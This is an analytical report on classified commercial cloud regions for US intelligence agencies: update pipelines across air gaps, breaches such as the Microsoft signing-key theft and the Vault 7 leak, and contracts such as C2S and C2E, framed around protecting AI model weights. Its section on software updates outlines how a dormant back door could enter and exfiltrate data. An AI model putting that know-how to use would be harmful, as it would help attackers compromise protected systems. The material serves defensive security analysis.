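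After authorization, the provider scans for weaknesses every month and undergoes an assessment every year. It must give 30 days' notice of any "significant change", meaning one likely to affect the system's security. DISA passes the notice to the agencies that use the cloud, and assessors test the system again after the change. If the provider makes a risky change without approval, DISA can withdraw the authorization, though it calls this "an extreme measure" and would first work with the provider on a solution. The threat is less credible because withdrawal would also hurt agencies that had built their systems on the cloud.

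### Following a software update inside

Suppose a commercial AWS engineer with no clearance finds a fault in the program that stores customers' files, and her fix has to reach a Top Secret region. AWS has described the technology for transferring it, but less is public about how the company checks its own code, so the steps described here before and after the transfer are based on ordinary practice at large software companies.

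A colleague reviews the engineer's change and approves it. An automated build system combines her code with other components, some of them open-source, and produces a program that the servers can run. After the program is tested for errors, the build system signs it so that a recipient can confirm that it came from AWS and that nobody has altered it since. AWS might install it in a few commercial locations and watch for problems before sending it further.

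The program now has to pass from an unclassified network to a Top Secret one. This cross-domain transfer needs a controlled interface. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes two types. A one-way transfer device often uses a single optical fiber with a light source at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end, so nothing can travel back. A data guard inspects files and lets through those that satisfy its rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency requires a high-assurance one-way device between a Top Secret network and any network with a lower classification, including Secret (GCSB, 2025).

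AWS has its own transfer service, called Diode. A sender puts a file into Amazon's ordinary cloud storage, and Diode delivers it to another security domain, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), which the company now labels historical. At that time Diode existed only to support the US government, and companies could use it only to supply the government with data or services. AWS reported that Diode followed the Directive 503 process, including an assessment by a joint test team. Amazon's own updates may take another route, but Diode shows that transfers between security domains can be automated and that one company can run both networks and the transfer service between them.

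Inside the region, cleared operators would check the signature, scan the file again and test the program on a few machines before installing it everywhere. An accrediting official might never see the change, because the Secret rules require notice only of significant changes, and a small repair to a storage program might not count as one.

Malicious code could enter at almost any of these steps. The engineer could write it herself, or someone could submit it through her stolen account. An open-source component could already contain it when AWS downloads it. An attacker inside the build system could add it after the human review, and the system would sign the altered program, which would then pass the signature check. A corrupt operator inside the region could replace the file after it arrives.

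The inspections at the boundary should catch known malware and files of the wrong type, but a good back door looks like neither. It might be a few lines that resemble an ordinary programming mistake, in a program authorized to read customers' files. A one-way device won't stop it, because the update is traveling in the permitted direction. According to OPSWAT's *Into the Breach*, attackers "weaponize routine updates" to get from less secure networks into more secure ones. OPSWAT sells products against this threat and has a reason to stress it, but any network that needs updates is exposed to this kind of attack.

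After the code gets in, the air gap limits its ability to steal secrets more than its ability to commit sabotage. In a commercial cloud, the code could contact its author for instructions and send files out. In a Top Secret region, it would have to follow a plan written in advance, such as deleting files on a chosen date or weakening the encryption. To get secrets out, it would have to rely on an accomplice with a clearance or hide them in a file that an agency later approves for release to a lower network.

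The air gap also makes the system harder to repair. If a fix fails inside the region, an engineer outside cannot log in to find out why, and the operators cannot simply send her the error log, since it may contain classified information. They may have to describe the fault in general terms or wait for a programmer with a clearance.

### The price of isolation

In 2017, when AWS announced its Secret region, one of its executives promised the intelligence agencies "a constant flow of the latest technology." Public evidence of how quickly that technology arrives is indirect. In 2019 the CIA proposed a 90-day limit for priority services, but this was a goal and does not establish how quickly providers delivered them.

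AI models offer a rough check on the delay before services reach a classified region, because their dates are public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the AWS Top Secret cloud about seven months after Anthropic first released it in June 2024. Microsoft's GPT-4 system went live on its air-gapped cloud about fourteen months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Large models may well take longer than other services because they need special chips, so these gaps do not measure the usual delay for a service such as a database.

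Commercial software often assumes conditions that a restricted region does not offer, according to the sellers of SHIFT, a product listed by AWS. For example, a program might try to download a component from the internet when it starts. SHIFT imitates air-gapped regions so that software companies can test their programs before deploying them there. AWS also directs customers to a separate list of services authorized at IL6, so they cannot assume that every commercial service is available.

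Evidence on hardware is weaker still. The launch dates of whole regions are public, but they do not show when a new generation of chips arrived in an existing region. A delay would be unsurprising, because the provider has to recover the cost of chips in a classified region from a few agencies.

Part of the delay comes from the rules, which require 30 days' notice for larger changes. That is a short wait for one change, but it adds up over many. If AWS had brought improvements into a Secret region at its 2013 pace of about 200 a year, and each had needed notice, about 16 would have been waiting at any time. In practice, many would be too small to need notice, and engineers can prepare a change during the notice period. But a reviewer who has to look at every change soon has little time for each one.

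Delaying updates also has a security benefit. If a classified region installs an update a month late, thousands of commercial customers will already have run it, and one of them may have noticed any back door it contains. This works well against careless or indiscriminate attackers but fails against code that stays inactive until it detects that it is in a classified region.

Delaying an update is dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. Once a provider releases the fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, which remains in the classified region until the update arrives. Few outsiders can reach the region, but a disloyal employee or code already inside can. A sensible operator would therefore speed up security fixes and hold back new features, but this gives attackers a reason to disguise their code as an urgent fix.

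The agencies mostly want finished services and can use last quarter's version, but waiting even a few days for material to cross the boundary would interrupt a frontier developer's research.

### GovCloud and the air-gapped regions

AWS GovCloud is less isolated than the classified regions. AWS says that GovCloud is physically isolated from its other regions and that only employees who are US citizens administer it. The Defense Department's rules for sensitive but unclassified data, Impact Levels 4 and 5, are slightly looser because they also allow permanent residents. AWS says GovCloud is authorized for both levels, its Secret region for Impact Level 6, and its commercial regions in the eastern and western United States for Impact Level 2, which covers public and other low-risk information.

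The main difference is the connection to outside networks. Customers can reach GovCloud over the internet, although defense users on the department's unclassified network pass through a government checkpoint. The provider can update it without a cross-domain transfer. Under DISA's rules, a cloud at these levels must keep working if the department cuts its own internet access during a conflict.

The rules on what a government cloud may share with the provider's commercial business are loose. Assessors must consider how far the cloud's management systems connect to the provider's corporate network, but DISA gives them no specific limit. DISA's rules for Impact Level 5 are also inconsistent. One passage allows software to separate the cloud from customers outside the federal government, while another requires separate hardware, with a note that the section is under review. At Impact Level 6,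 the rules clearly require separate hardware, and the management systems must also be on the closed network.

| | GovCloud | Secret region | Top Secret region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest data | Sensitive unclassified | Secret | Top Secret |
| Internet access | Yes, with controls | No ordinary connection | None, by the provider's account |
| Provider's staff | US citizens, by the provider's account | US citizens with clearances | US citizens with clearances, by the provider's account |
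| Management systems | No specific limit on links to the corporate network | On the closed Secret network | Separate, by inference |
| Updates | Can arrive over ordinary connections | Need a controlled transfer | Need a controlled transfer |

A model in a region like GovCloud could answer requests from the public, unlike one in an air-gapped region, but remote attackers could try to get in through the connection that carries those requests. A developer that chose the GovCloud design would get screened staff and dedicated buildings but give up the air gap, which is the strongest protection against remote theft.

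Amazon has the longest record of classified regions, with two for Top Secret data and two for Secret. When AWS introduced its first Secret region in 2017, it called it "readily available" to the intelligence agencies but wrote that officials "will" assess and accredit it, so the launch did not prove that the region was accredited. AWS now advertises IL6 and Directive 503 approval for its Secret cloud. For its Top Secret cloud, it cites the fourth revision of the federal catalog of security controls. The Defense Department told its IL6 providers to move to the fifth revision by the end of 2025. The intelligence agencies may follow a different timetable, or the company's page may be out of date.

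Microsoft sells two classified clouds, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. The Secret version has IL6 authorization and connects directly to SIPRNet. Microsoft calls it the "first and only" classified cloud to receive the highest possible IL6 authorization, but Amazon also has IL6 authorization, so the claim either depends on a narrow definition of "highest" or is out of date.

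The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud can run in a customer's own data center without a connection to Google. Oracle says its National Security Regions are disconnected from the internet. Both companies can compete for orders under C2E, but an official still has to accredit each system that will hold classified data.

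## How well the separation has held, on the public record

A foreign intelligence service that broke into a Top Secret region would try to hide the breach, and the government would probably classify the details if it found out. The lack of a well-known breach is therefore weak evidence that the regions have not been breached.

Even the owner of a network may not know about a theft. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material on the CIA's hacking tools, which an employee had stolen almost a year earlier without the agency noticing. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) admitted that if the thief had given the files to a hostile state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The investigators thought the same was true of most data on the agency's mission systems, which its operational units managed themselves.

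Government inspectors examine this kind of work but publish little of what they find. The intelligence community's inspector general must write a classified report twice a year but an unclassified one only "as appropriate" (*Semiannual Report*, 2026). The NSA's inspector general released an unclassified report for the first time in 2018. According to MeriTalk, that report summarized audits with numerous criticisms of how the NSA governed its computing, but the audits themselves stayed on a classified website.

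### Praise from officials, warnings from inspectors

The strongest claims about C2S come from officials speaking at Amazon events. John Edwards, then the CIA's chief information officer, said that nothing in computing was totally invincible but that C2S was "pretty close", according to Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says* (2017). He noted that the cloud had no internet connection, that the CIA and AWS had added their own protections, and that it sat behind the agency's "guards, gates and guns". In Defense One's *CIA Official* (2018), Sean Roche of the agency's digital directorate claimed that the cloud "on its weakest day" was more secure than the older kind of system. Sue Gordon, then the second most senior official at ODNI, said that the agencies trusted their clouds "more than our legacy systems" and could install security fixes more effectively, according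 to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity has done more to drive government cloud use*.

These officials were customers praising a supplier at the supplier's conference, and the reports of their talks contain no figures on security. Roche and Gordon were also comparing the cloud with a low standard. The CIA's investigators had found in 2017 that many of its older systems did not monitor what users did. A cloud could be far more secure than those systems and still be breached by a capable state.

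The agencies' actions are better evidence. The NSA had its own cloud, but by December 2024 it was three or four years into moving its capabilities to Amazon's, and its chief information officer told an AWS conference that new data centers were on the way, Nextgov reported. The NSA would hardly have done this if it thought Amazon's cloud leaked. But it also wanted easier access to commercial technology, so it may have accepted some extra risk to get it.

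The intelligence community's inspector general sounded more worried and planned an audit of the agencies' move to the shared cloud. emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016) quotes the plan, which includes a warning that a weakness at one agency "may put all IC elements at risk". A survey of ten agencies had suggested that some interpreted the rules differently from others or did not fully know their responsibilities. The inspector general wanted to compare how the agencies authorized their systems on the cloud and expected to report by the end of 2016. The concern was mainly about the agencies as customers, since an agency can give the wrong people access to its files even if Amazon runs its machines perfectly.

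The Pentagon's inspector general found a related weakness in how the armed services approve commercial clouds. MeriTalk reported that the services' authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents for three cloud offerings. According to the trade site The Stack, the three had "significant unmitigated vulnerabilities", though the inspector general redacted the number. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves clouds for unclassified federal data, had authorized all three, so the audit probably provides little direct evidence about classified regions. But officials who accredit those regions also rely on other people's assessments.

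### A stolen signing key

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together government and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents, until the Trump administration disbanded it.

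When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves to the mail service who the user is. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail service accepts tokens that have a valid signature. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing any passwords.

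The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, because Microsoft used separate systems and keys for consumers and for organizations such as the State Department. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place to look up valid keys of both kinds, and it did not adequately update the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, the organizations' mail service accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys because the manual process had contributed to a major outage.

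The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. They had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China.

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion when it spotted unusual access to the department's mail systems on June 15. The next day an alert the team had written went off several times, and the team contacted Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, including a dishonest employee and a secret quantum computer, but nine months later it still did not know. The board concluded that the intrusion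 "was preventable and should never have occurred".

In this case the accounts and control plane layer failed. Microsoft had separated consumers from organizations in software, and a software mistake removed the separation. An air gap would very probably have stopped the hackers, who had to present their forged tokens to a mail service over the internet. A classified region isn't connected to the internet, but its software is a close copy of the commercial version and may contain the same mistake.

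An air gap around the region also doesn't protect the provider's corporate network. The same hackers had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the computer of an engineer from a company Microsoft had recently bought, and Microsoft believes they took sensitive information about its login systems. Google linked them to the group that had broken into its own network in 2009. That group wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems and which engineers worked on it. A spy trying to hide something in an update for a classified region would want the same information.

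### Chinese engineers and American escorts

In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's clouds. The department's rules reserve access to its sensitive data for American citizens, nationals and permanent residents, so Microsoft used the engineers without giving them accounts. An engineer in China joined an online call with a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, and sent the commands for a repair. The escort entered them into the government's system.

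The clouds involved held sensitive but unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5. DISA acknowledged that escorts worked "in select unclassified environments". ProPublica did not report the practice in Secret or Top Secret regions, but it later found similar escorting in a Microsoft cloud for civilian agencies that holds less sensitive data.

The escorts often could not judge what they were entering. One team of about 50, employed by the staffing company Insight Global, handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's engineers in China. The company advertised a job starting at $18 an hour, for which a Secret clearance was the main requirement and technical skills were desirable. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said that if a program with a harmless name did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Federal guidance for repairs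 in restricted offices calls for escorts who are both cleared and technically qualified.

Microsoft responded that it had other protections, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the escort system, argued that these controls and the activity logs left minimal risk. The case is evidence that spies had an opportunity, but ProPublica could not establish whether any of the engineers had attacked the government.

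The staff layer failed, although Microsoft could argue that it had followed the rules because no foreign engineer touched the system directly. Oversight failed too. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica obtained one of its security plans, which did not mention foreign engineers. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known". A former Insight Global contractor had complained to a Pentagon hotline in 2024, and DISA's inspector general referred the matter to management and closed the case.

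Within days of the revelation, Microsoft promised to stop using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's clouds, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he expected suppliers to put national security ahead of profit, and the department planned an audit, though ProPublica could not determine who would conduct it. In September the department banned cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). It also told suppliers to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, which implies that engineers in other countries may still work on the systems.

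An air-gapped region would have prevented these calls, because an engineer in China could not use the internet to send commands to an operator inside it. The rules for Secret clouds also require cleared citizens. But an operator who installs an update written by someone else may understand it no better than the escorts understood the commands they were given, although the operator has time to test it first.

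Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's case to federal officials, defended the company's foreign workforce by asking a FedRAMP official whether only American citizens had worked on the products the government bought from companies such as IBM. The official could not be sure. Officials had suggested that Microsoft hire citizens to maintain the cloud directly, but Crowley said the labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. He described using escorts instead as "the path of least resistance".

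### The CIA loses its own software

The Vault 7 theft, which WikiLeaks exposed in 2017, is the closest of these cases to a theft of model weights. The CIA lost valuable software that its own staff had written, and it could not get the copies back.

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote its hacking tools on a development network called DevLAN, separate from the agency's main network. Joshua Schulte, one of the developers, had also administered one of DevLAN's servers. In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after he had a dispute with a colleague. He used his administrator privileges to regain access to a project he had left. The managers noticed, warned him and ordered that developers lose those privileges.

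The CIA acted too late, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. Schulte had secretly kept a way back into the server. On April 20 he restored his access privileges, copied the archives of the center's tools from the backups and deleted hundreds of log files. He then sent the archives to WikiLeaks from home. WikiLeaks published classified material from them 26 times between March and November 2017. The Justice Department estimates that this cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Schulte's 40-year sentence also covers other crimes.

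The CIA investigators estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because DevLAN had no user monitoring and the investigators had to make educated guesses. Users shared administrator passwords, could see old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable storage. The agency had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments.

DevLAN had nevertheless passed its accreditation and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The investigators blamed a culture that put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security, in a unit under pressure to produce new tools. A frontier AI laboratory works under similar pressure. The investigators recommended that the agency separate its tools and the people who worked on them, and give each person access only to what their job required.

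The staff layer and the controls inside the network both failed. DevLAN's separation from other networks made no difference, because Schulte already worked there. An air-gapped cloud region with the same passwords and lack of monitoring would not have prevented the loss either.

Some files may have been protected by their size. The center kept the final versions of its tools in a folder of several terabytes called Gold. The investigators judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, because the folder was better protected, its size made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. The weights of a frontier model can also take up a terabyte or more, so limits on how much data anyone can copy out might protect them too. But with an upper estimate of 34 terabytes, the investigators could not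 rule out a much larger theft.

The public can read parts of the investigation only because it became evidence in a court case about the theft. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity requirements for other federal agencies, expecting them to exceed those requirements voluntarily. Wyden called the exemption a mistake.

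### Insiders with lawful access

Schulte had to get around a decision to remove his access, but other insiders have taken secrets through systems they were allowed to use. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who gave classified files to journalists in 2013, could open and download material that officials said should have been out of his reach, Nextgov reported. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, maintained computer networks at a base in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified documents with acquaintances on Discord, an online chat service. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

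In both cases the staff layer failed. The government had vetted both men and judged them trustworthy, and its computers did not limit their access to what they needed for their jobs. An air gap would not have stopped either man, because both worked on closed government networks and took the information out of the building themselves.

Teixeira at first copied out text and later took documents home to photograph. Nobody can steal a terabyte of weights that way. A thief would need a storage device or a fast connection, so a developer could concentrate on controlling those. Snowden's case is less reassuring because he took digital files in bulk.

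The government was slow to check whether it had fixed the problem. Congress ordered the Pentagon's inspector general to examine how well the NSA limited and monitored its privileged users, such as administrators, who have unusually wide access. Emptywheel noted that the inspector general planned to begin in January 2016, two and a half years after Snowden's leak. Michael Atkinson, a later inspector general of the intelligence community, was still telling ODNI to reduce the risk that a trusted privileged user could take or destroy classified data. His specific recommendations are classified, according to CyberScoop's *Improve controls on classified information, inspector general tells U.S. intelligence community*.

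### Outsiders, insiders and the value of logs

On this record, isolation helps most against outsiders who need a live connection. The hackers with the stolen key needed one, and so would a spy among Microsoft's engineers in China. Isolation helps much less against people who already have access, or against outsiders who recruit them.

Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira are a skewed sample, though, because they became known when the material they took appeared in public. An insider who secretly gave files to a foreign service would be harder to discover, and the government might not announce the discovery. Such spies are therefore probably more common than these cases suggest, and they are the insiders an AI developer would have most reason to fear.

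Classified clouds may still guard against insiders better than the systems they replaced. In an older arrangement, each unit could run its own servers and decide how closely to watch them, as the CIA's hackers did. Before C2S launched, Nextgov described a plan in which analysts would need permission to open information and the cloud, because it was standardized and automated, would log all activity for analysis in near real time. Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) reports an argument by Jason Hess, cloud security manager at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that one shared infrastructure is easier to lock down than many old data centers because it is less complex.

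The Vault 7 findings support this argument, because DevLAN lacked the monitoring that C2S was supposed to provide. If a separate team had held copies of the logs, Schulte could not have hidden his activity by deleting the ones on the server. The State Department's experience is also encouraging, because the department used a good log and its own alert to catch foreign hackers whom its provider had missed.

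But someone has to collect the right logs and act on them quickly. The State Department needed a premium license to get its log. Schulte's managers detected his first misuse of administrator powers, but he still carried out the theft days later. A shared cloud also gives its most powerful administrators wider reach than a single unit's network would. The officials who praised the cloud's security did not say how many insiders it had caught, so the case that it controls insiders better rests mostly on its design.

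## From one provider to five

The intelligence agencies had alternatives to Amazon's C2S cloud, and by 2019 they had bought services from several commercial vendors, as the CIA noted in its market survey that year. But moving a system built on Amazon's cloud to another one was expensive.

### What it costs to leave

Provider dependence is what it would cost a customer to move its data, software, skills and accreditation to a rival provider.

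- **Data:** the agency must copy its files, check that they arrived intact and usually pay for both clouds during the move.
- **Software:** a program that needs only an ordinary Linux server moves fairly easily. One built around an Amazon service such as Kinesis needs rewriting for a rival's equivalent.
- **Skills:** administrators who know Amazon's tools must learn new ones, or the agency must find cleared people who already know them.
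- **Accreditation:** officials must assess the agency's system again on the new cloud, even if the rival's cloud is itself accredited.

Suppose an agency pays Amazon $10 million a year, a rival offers the same service for $8 million a year, and moving would cost $9 million. Over four years the agency would save $8 million by moving, which is less than the move costs, so it stays with Amazon even though the rival charges 20 percent less.

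C2S fixed its catalog prices in advance, so Amazon could not raise the price of a listed service once an agency relied on it. That protection lasted only until the contract ended, while switching providers became more expensive with every program the agencies wrote for Amazon's services. In negotiations after the contract ended, Amazon would know that leaving would be expensive for the customer. Fixed prices also give a provider no incentive to fix faults quickly or add the products an agency wants, and if commercial prices fall, the customer can end up paying too much.

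The CIA tried to address several of these problems in its plans for C2E. It wanted providers to adjust their prices within a month of any commercial price change, and to pay "significant penalties" if they missed their promised service levels. It also wanted them to help agencies move off their clouds when the mission required it or the contract expired. The CIA defined portability as the ability to move data and run on different clouds "at an acceptable cost", without saying what cost was acceptable. Terms like these make it easier to move data and some software, but they help much less with transferring skills and accreditation.

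### Five companies and three parts

The CIA awarded C2E in November 2020, well before July 2021, the latest date it had given companies at a March 2019 briefing (CIA, 2019). The agency would not confirm how many companies had won or who they were (Cornillie, *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*), but the five winners identified themselves.

The planning documents describe a five-year base period and two five-year options. Edwards (2020) reported the same terms from a later draft. The base period would therefore have ended around November 2025. The CIA has not announced that it exercised the first option, but it very probably did, because Amazon is offering discounts under the contract until October 2030. The most precise public figure for the contract's value is "tens of billions" of dollars.

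The CIA had wanted C2S on government premises. Its draft terms for C2E asked for clouds both on and off government property, anywhere in the world and in space. After an initial contract review, each provider would have 30 days to open an unclassified service, 180 days for Secret and 270 days for Top Secret. The signed contracts may differ.

C2E has three parts, which the CIA planned to buy in two phases. The five companies hold the first part, which covers foundational cloud services such as servers, storage and general-purpose software. The second part covers specialized software and platforms, under separate contracts that other suppliers can win. The third is a management contract to help the agencies use these clouds together.

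The management contract shows how much extra work using several providers creates. Cornillie's *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract* describes plans for a company that would act as an intermediary between the agencies and the five providers, train users and report on the program's performance. The contract could last seven years, and Bloomberg Government estimated its value at $1 billion to $5 billion. The CIA planned to give it to a single company, so the agencies could end up depending on that company even as they reduced their dependence on a single cloud provider.

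The CIA issues task orders under C2E for itself and the other agencies, and the five companies compete for them, Nextgov reported. The CIA planned to pay fixed prices for these orders. In a 2019 survey, it asked companies to suggest an ordering process, but the process it chose is not public. Ordinary federal purchasing rules generally give every company on such a contract a fair chance at each sizable order. An agency can skip this competition, for example, if only one company can do the work or if the order follows logically from an earlier one. Both exceptions are easier to justify when an agency already depends on one provider.

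The public has learned very little about the orders since 2020. The CIA has published no total and no breakdown by company, and most press coverage of C2E dates from the week of the awards. Nobody outside the government and its suppliers can say whether the five companies share the work fairly evenly or Amazon gets nearly all of it.

### JEDI, the NSA and two allies

The Defense Department took the opposite approach with the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single-provider contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019. Oracle, IBM and Amazon all brought legal challenges at various stages, and Amazon alleged political interference by President Trump, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now that's multicloud* (2020). The department canceled JEDI in July 2021. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google,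 Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion.

A single award gives losing companies a strong reason to sue, because they may be shut out for ten years. Under a contract like C2E, a company that loses one order can bid for the next. John Sherman, then the intelligence community's chief information officer, still declined to criticize JEDI. He said in FedScoop's *Intelligence CIO confirms plans for C2E multi-cloud procurement, defends JEDI* (2019) that the intelligence community and the Defense Department were at different stages. He also denied that using several providers meant repudiating C2S. FedScoop's *CIA quietly awards C2E cloud contract possibly worth billions* reports that he later said the agencies wanted "best-athlete capabilities", with officers choosing whichever cloud suited their work.

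The NSA still chose a single provider for a separate contract called WildandStormy, for which it invited bids in November 2020, the same month as the C2E awards. GAO's *Microsoft Corporation* (2021) confirms the main terms: one winner, a maximum of $10 billion, and five years with an option for five more. The guaranteed minimum was $1 million, compared with the $25 million that Amazon had named for C2S. Four companies ran the NSA's test programs on their commercial clouds, and only Amazon and Microsoft went on to the next stage. Amazon won in July 2021, although its sample orders came to $482 million, compared with $422 million for Microsoft's.

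Microsoft protested, and GAO upheld the protest in October. The NSA's evaluators had marked Microsoft down because they believed a contract with DISA, the Defense Department's cloud approver, would let DISA hold up new services for the NSA. No such contract existed, and the NSA admitted it had "assumed" or "guessed" there was one. The evaluators had also praised Amazon for short network delays, but Amazon, unlike Microsoft, had left out the delay added by network equipment.

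GAO rejected Microsoft's complaint about the NSA's preference for dedicated facilities. Amazon had offered Top Secret regions for the NSA alone, whereas Microsoft's data centers also served other intelligence agencies. The NSA worried that Microsoft had not explained whose work would come first if capacity ran short. An AI developer that shared a classified region with government agencies would have the same worry, and the agencies' work would probably come first.

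The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose Amazon again in February 2022. Microsoft did not protest a second time, Federal News Network reported. An anonymous source told the outlet that another protest would only have caused delay and possibly harmed national security.

| Contract | Buyer | Winners | Maximum value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2E | CIA, for all the intelligence agencies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM | Not published | In use |
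| JEDI | Defense Department | Microsoft | $10 billion | Canceled in 2021 |
| JWCC | Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion | In use |
| WildandStormy | NSA | Amazon | $10 billion | Awarded again in 2022 after a protest |

Britain and Australia have also bought classified clouds from Amazon. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Britain's spy agencies GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had signed a contract with AWS that year, and that the data would stay in Britain. The price is not public, though industry estimates put it at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a Top Secret cloud, which a local AWS subsidiary would build in Australia. Both countries depend on a single foreign-owned provider.

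### Did competition become real?

Amazon had a long lead when the CIA awarded C2E. AWS was the only one of the five providers approved to hold data at every level up to Top Secret, and Microsoft was one step below, according to Washington Technology. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud became generally available in August 2021, about seven years after Amazon's. C2S also ran until 2023, so Amazon kept its old contract for three years while its rivals were getting started on the new one.

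The government had helped create this lead. Federal News Network's unnamed sources complained that the agencies had supported the development of Amazon's classified cloud under C2S, while its rivals received nothing similar. The sources may have been close to those rivals, but Amazon did have an advantage. When Microsoft claimed that Amazon's accreditation plan for WildandStormy was risky, the NSA replied that Amazon had already been through the process when a joint NSA and CIA team accredited its C2S facility.

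The NSA contest shows that Amazon's lead was shrinking. In December 2020 Microsoft offered the agency existing data centers, while Amazon proposed to build new ones. Microsoft also underbid Amazon by about $60 million. Microsoft lost, but having a credible second bidder puts a customer in a much stronger position. Microsoft later beat Amazon to one important product, putting a GPT-4 model on an air-gapped cloud before Claude appeared in Amazon's Top Secret cloud.

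Competition is much weaker once an agency has built its systems on one provider's cloud. The Air Force's Cloud One platform uses several commercial clouds, but ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Lands $581M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Support* reports that the Air Force gave Amazon a $581.3 million contract for it without competition. Programs written for Amazon's services depend on those services, which no rival can bid to supply. AI hardware could weaken competition further. Maruccia's *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud* reports that Amazon is encouraging agencies to use its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Software tuned for Trainium would need more work before it could run in a rival's data center.

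Amazon says "many workloads have yet to migrate", and it is now trying to win that work. On June 30, 2026, it offered the 18 intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving systems to its cloud. Agencies can earn credits until October 2030 by moving qualifying systems. Channel Dive reported that the credits depend on migration milestones rather than on signing a contract. Spread evenly over the period, the full $1 billion would come to about $230 million a year, more than C2S could have averaged even on GAO's shorter timetable.

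The agencies may be getting a discount because Amazon has competitors. An agency with its own old servers can now move its work to Microsoft, Google, Oracle or IBM, or leave it where it is. The expense of moving is a good reason to stay put, so Amazon offers to cover some of it, but only after the move. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, agreed to a similar discount of up to $1 billion for other agencies. Amazon then proposed one for the intelligence agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). According to Amazon, CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said his agency will use the discount.

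The less flattering reading is that Amazon is giving credits now to secure years of revenue later. The credits lower the cost of moving to Amazon's cloud but not the cost of leaving it. They also go to the systems that rivals have the best chance of winning, because nobody has yet rewritten those systems for a particular cloud. The offer ends around the time C2E's first option would expire, when the government would have to decide whether to extend the contract for its last five years. By then many more systems could be running on Amazon's services. Amazon describes the offer as a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in", by which it means dependence on the suppliers of the agencies' old equipment.

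The two readings are compatible because a company has good reason to pay for new customers when it expects to keep them. The agencies probably have a real choice about where to put a new system, but much less choice about moving it later. An agency could take the credits and make it easier to switch providers by designing its systems to run on more than one cloud, but it would give up some of the specialized services that made Amazon's cloud attractive.

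An AI developer would face a worse version of the same problem. Few companies could offer it an accredited facility of the right size, and moving a large training project between them could delay it by months. The developer would want to agree on exit terms before moving in.

### The security of five clouds

With several providers, an agency that keeps a second copy of its system on another cloud can keep working if one provider has an outage, is sold or falls out with the government. A flaw in one company's login software, like the one hackers used to steal email from Microsoft's customers in 2023, does not automatically give attackers access to the other companies' clouds.

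But every provider brings its own cleared staff, control plane, code and route for software updates, and the government has to check them all. The CIA also wants data and applications to move between the clouds, so someone has to guard the connections between them. The company that manages the clouds together may need access to all of them, in which case an attacker who compromised that company could see the whole system.

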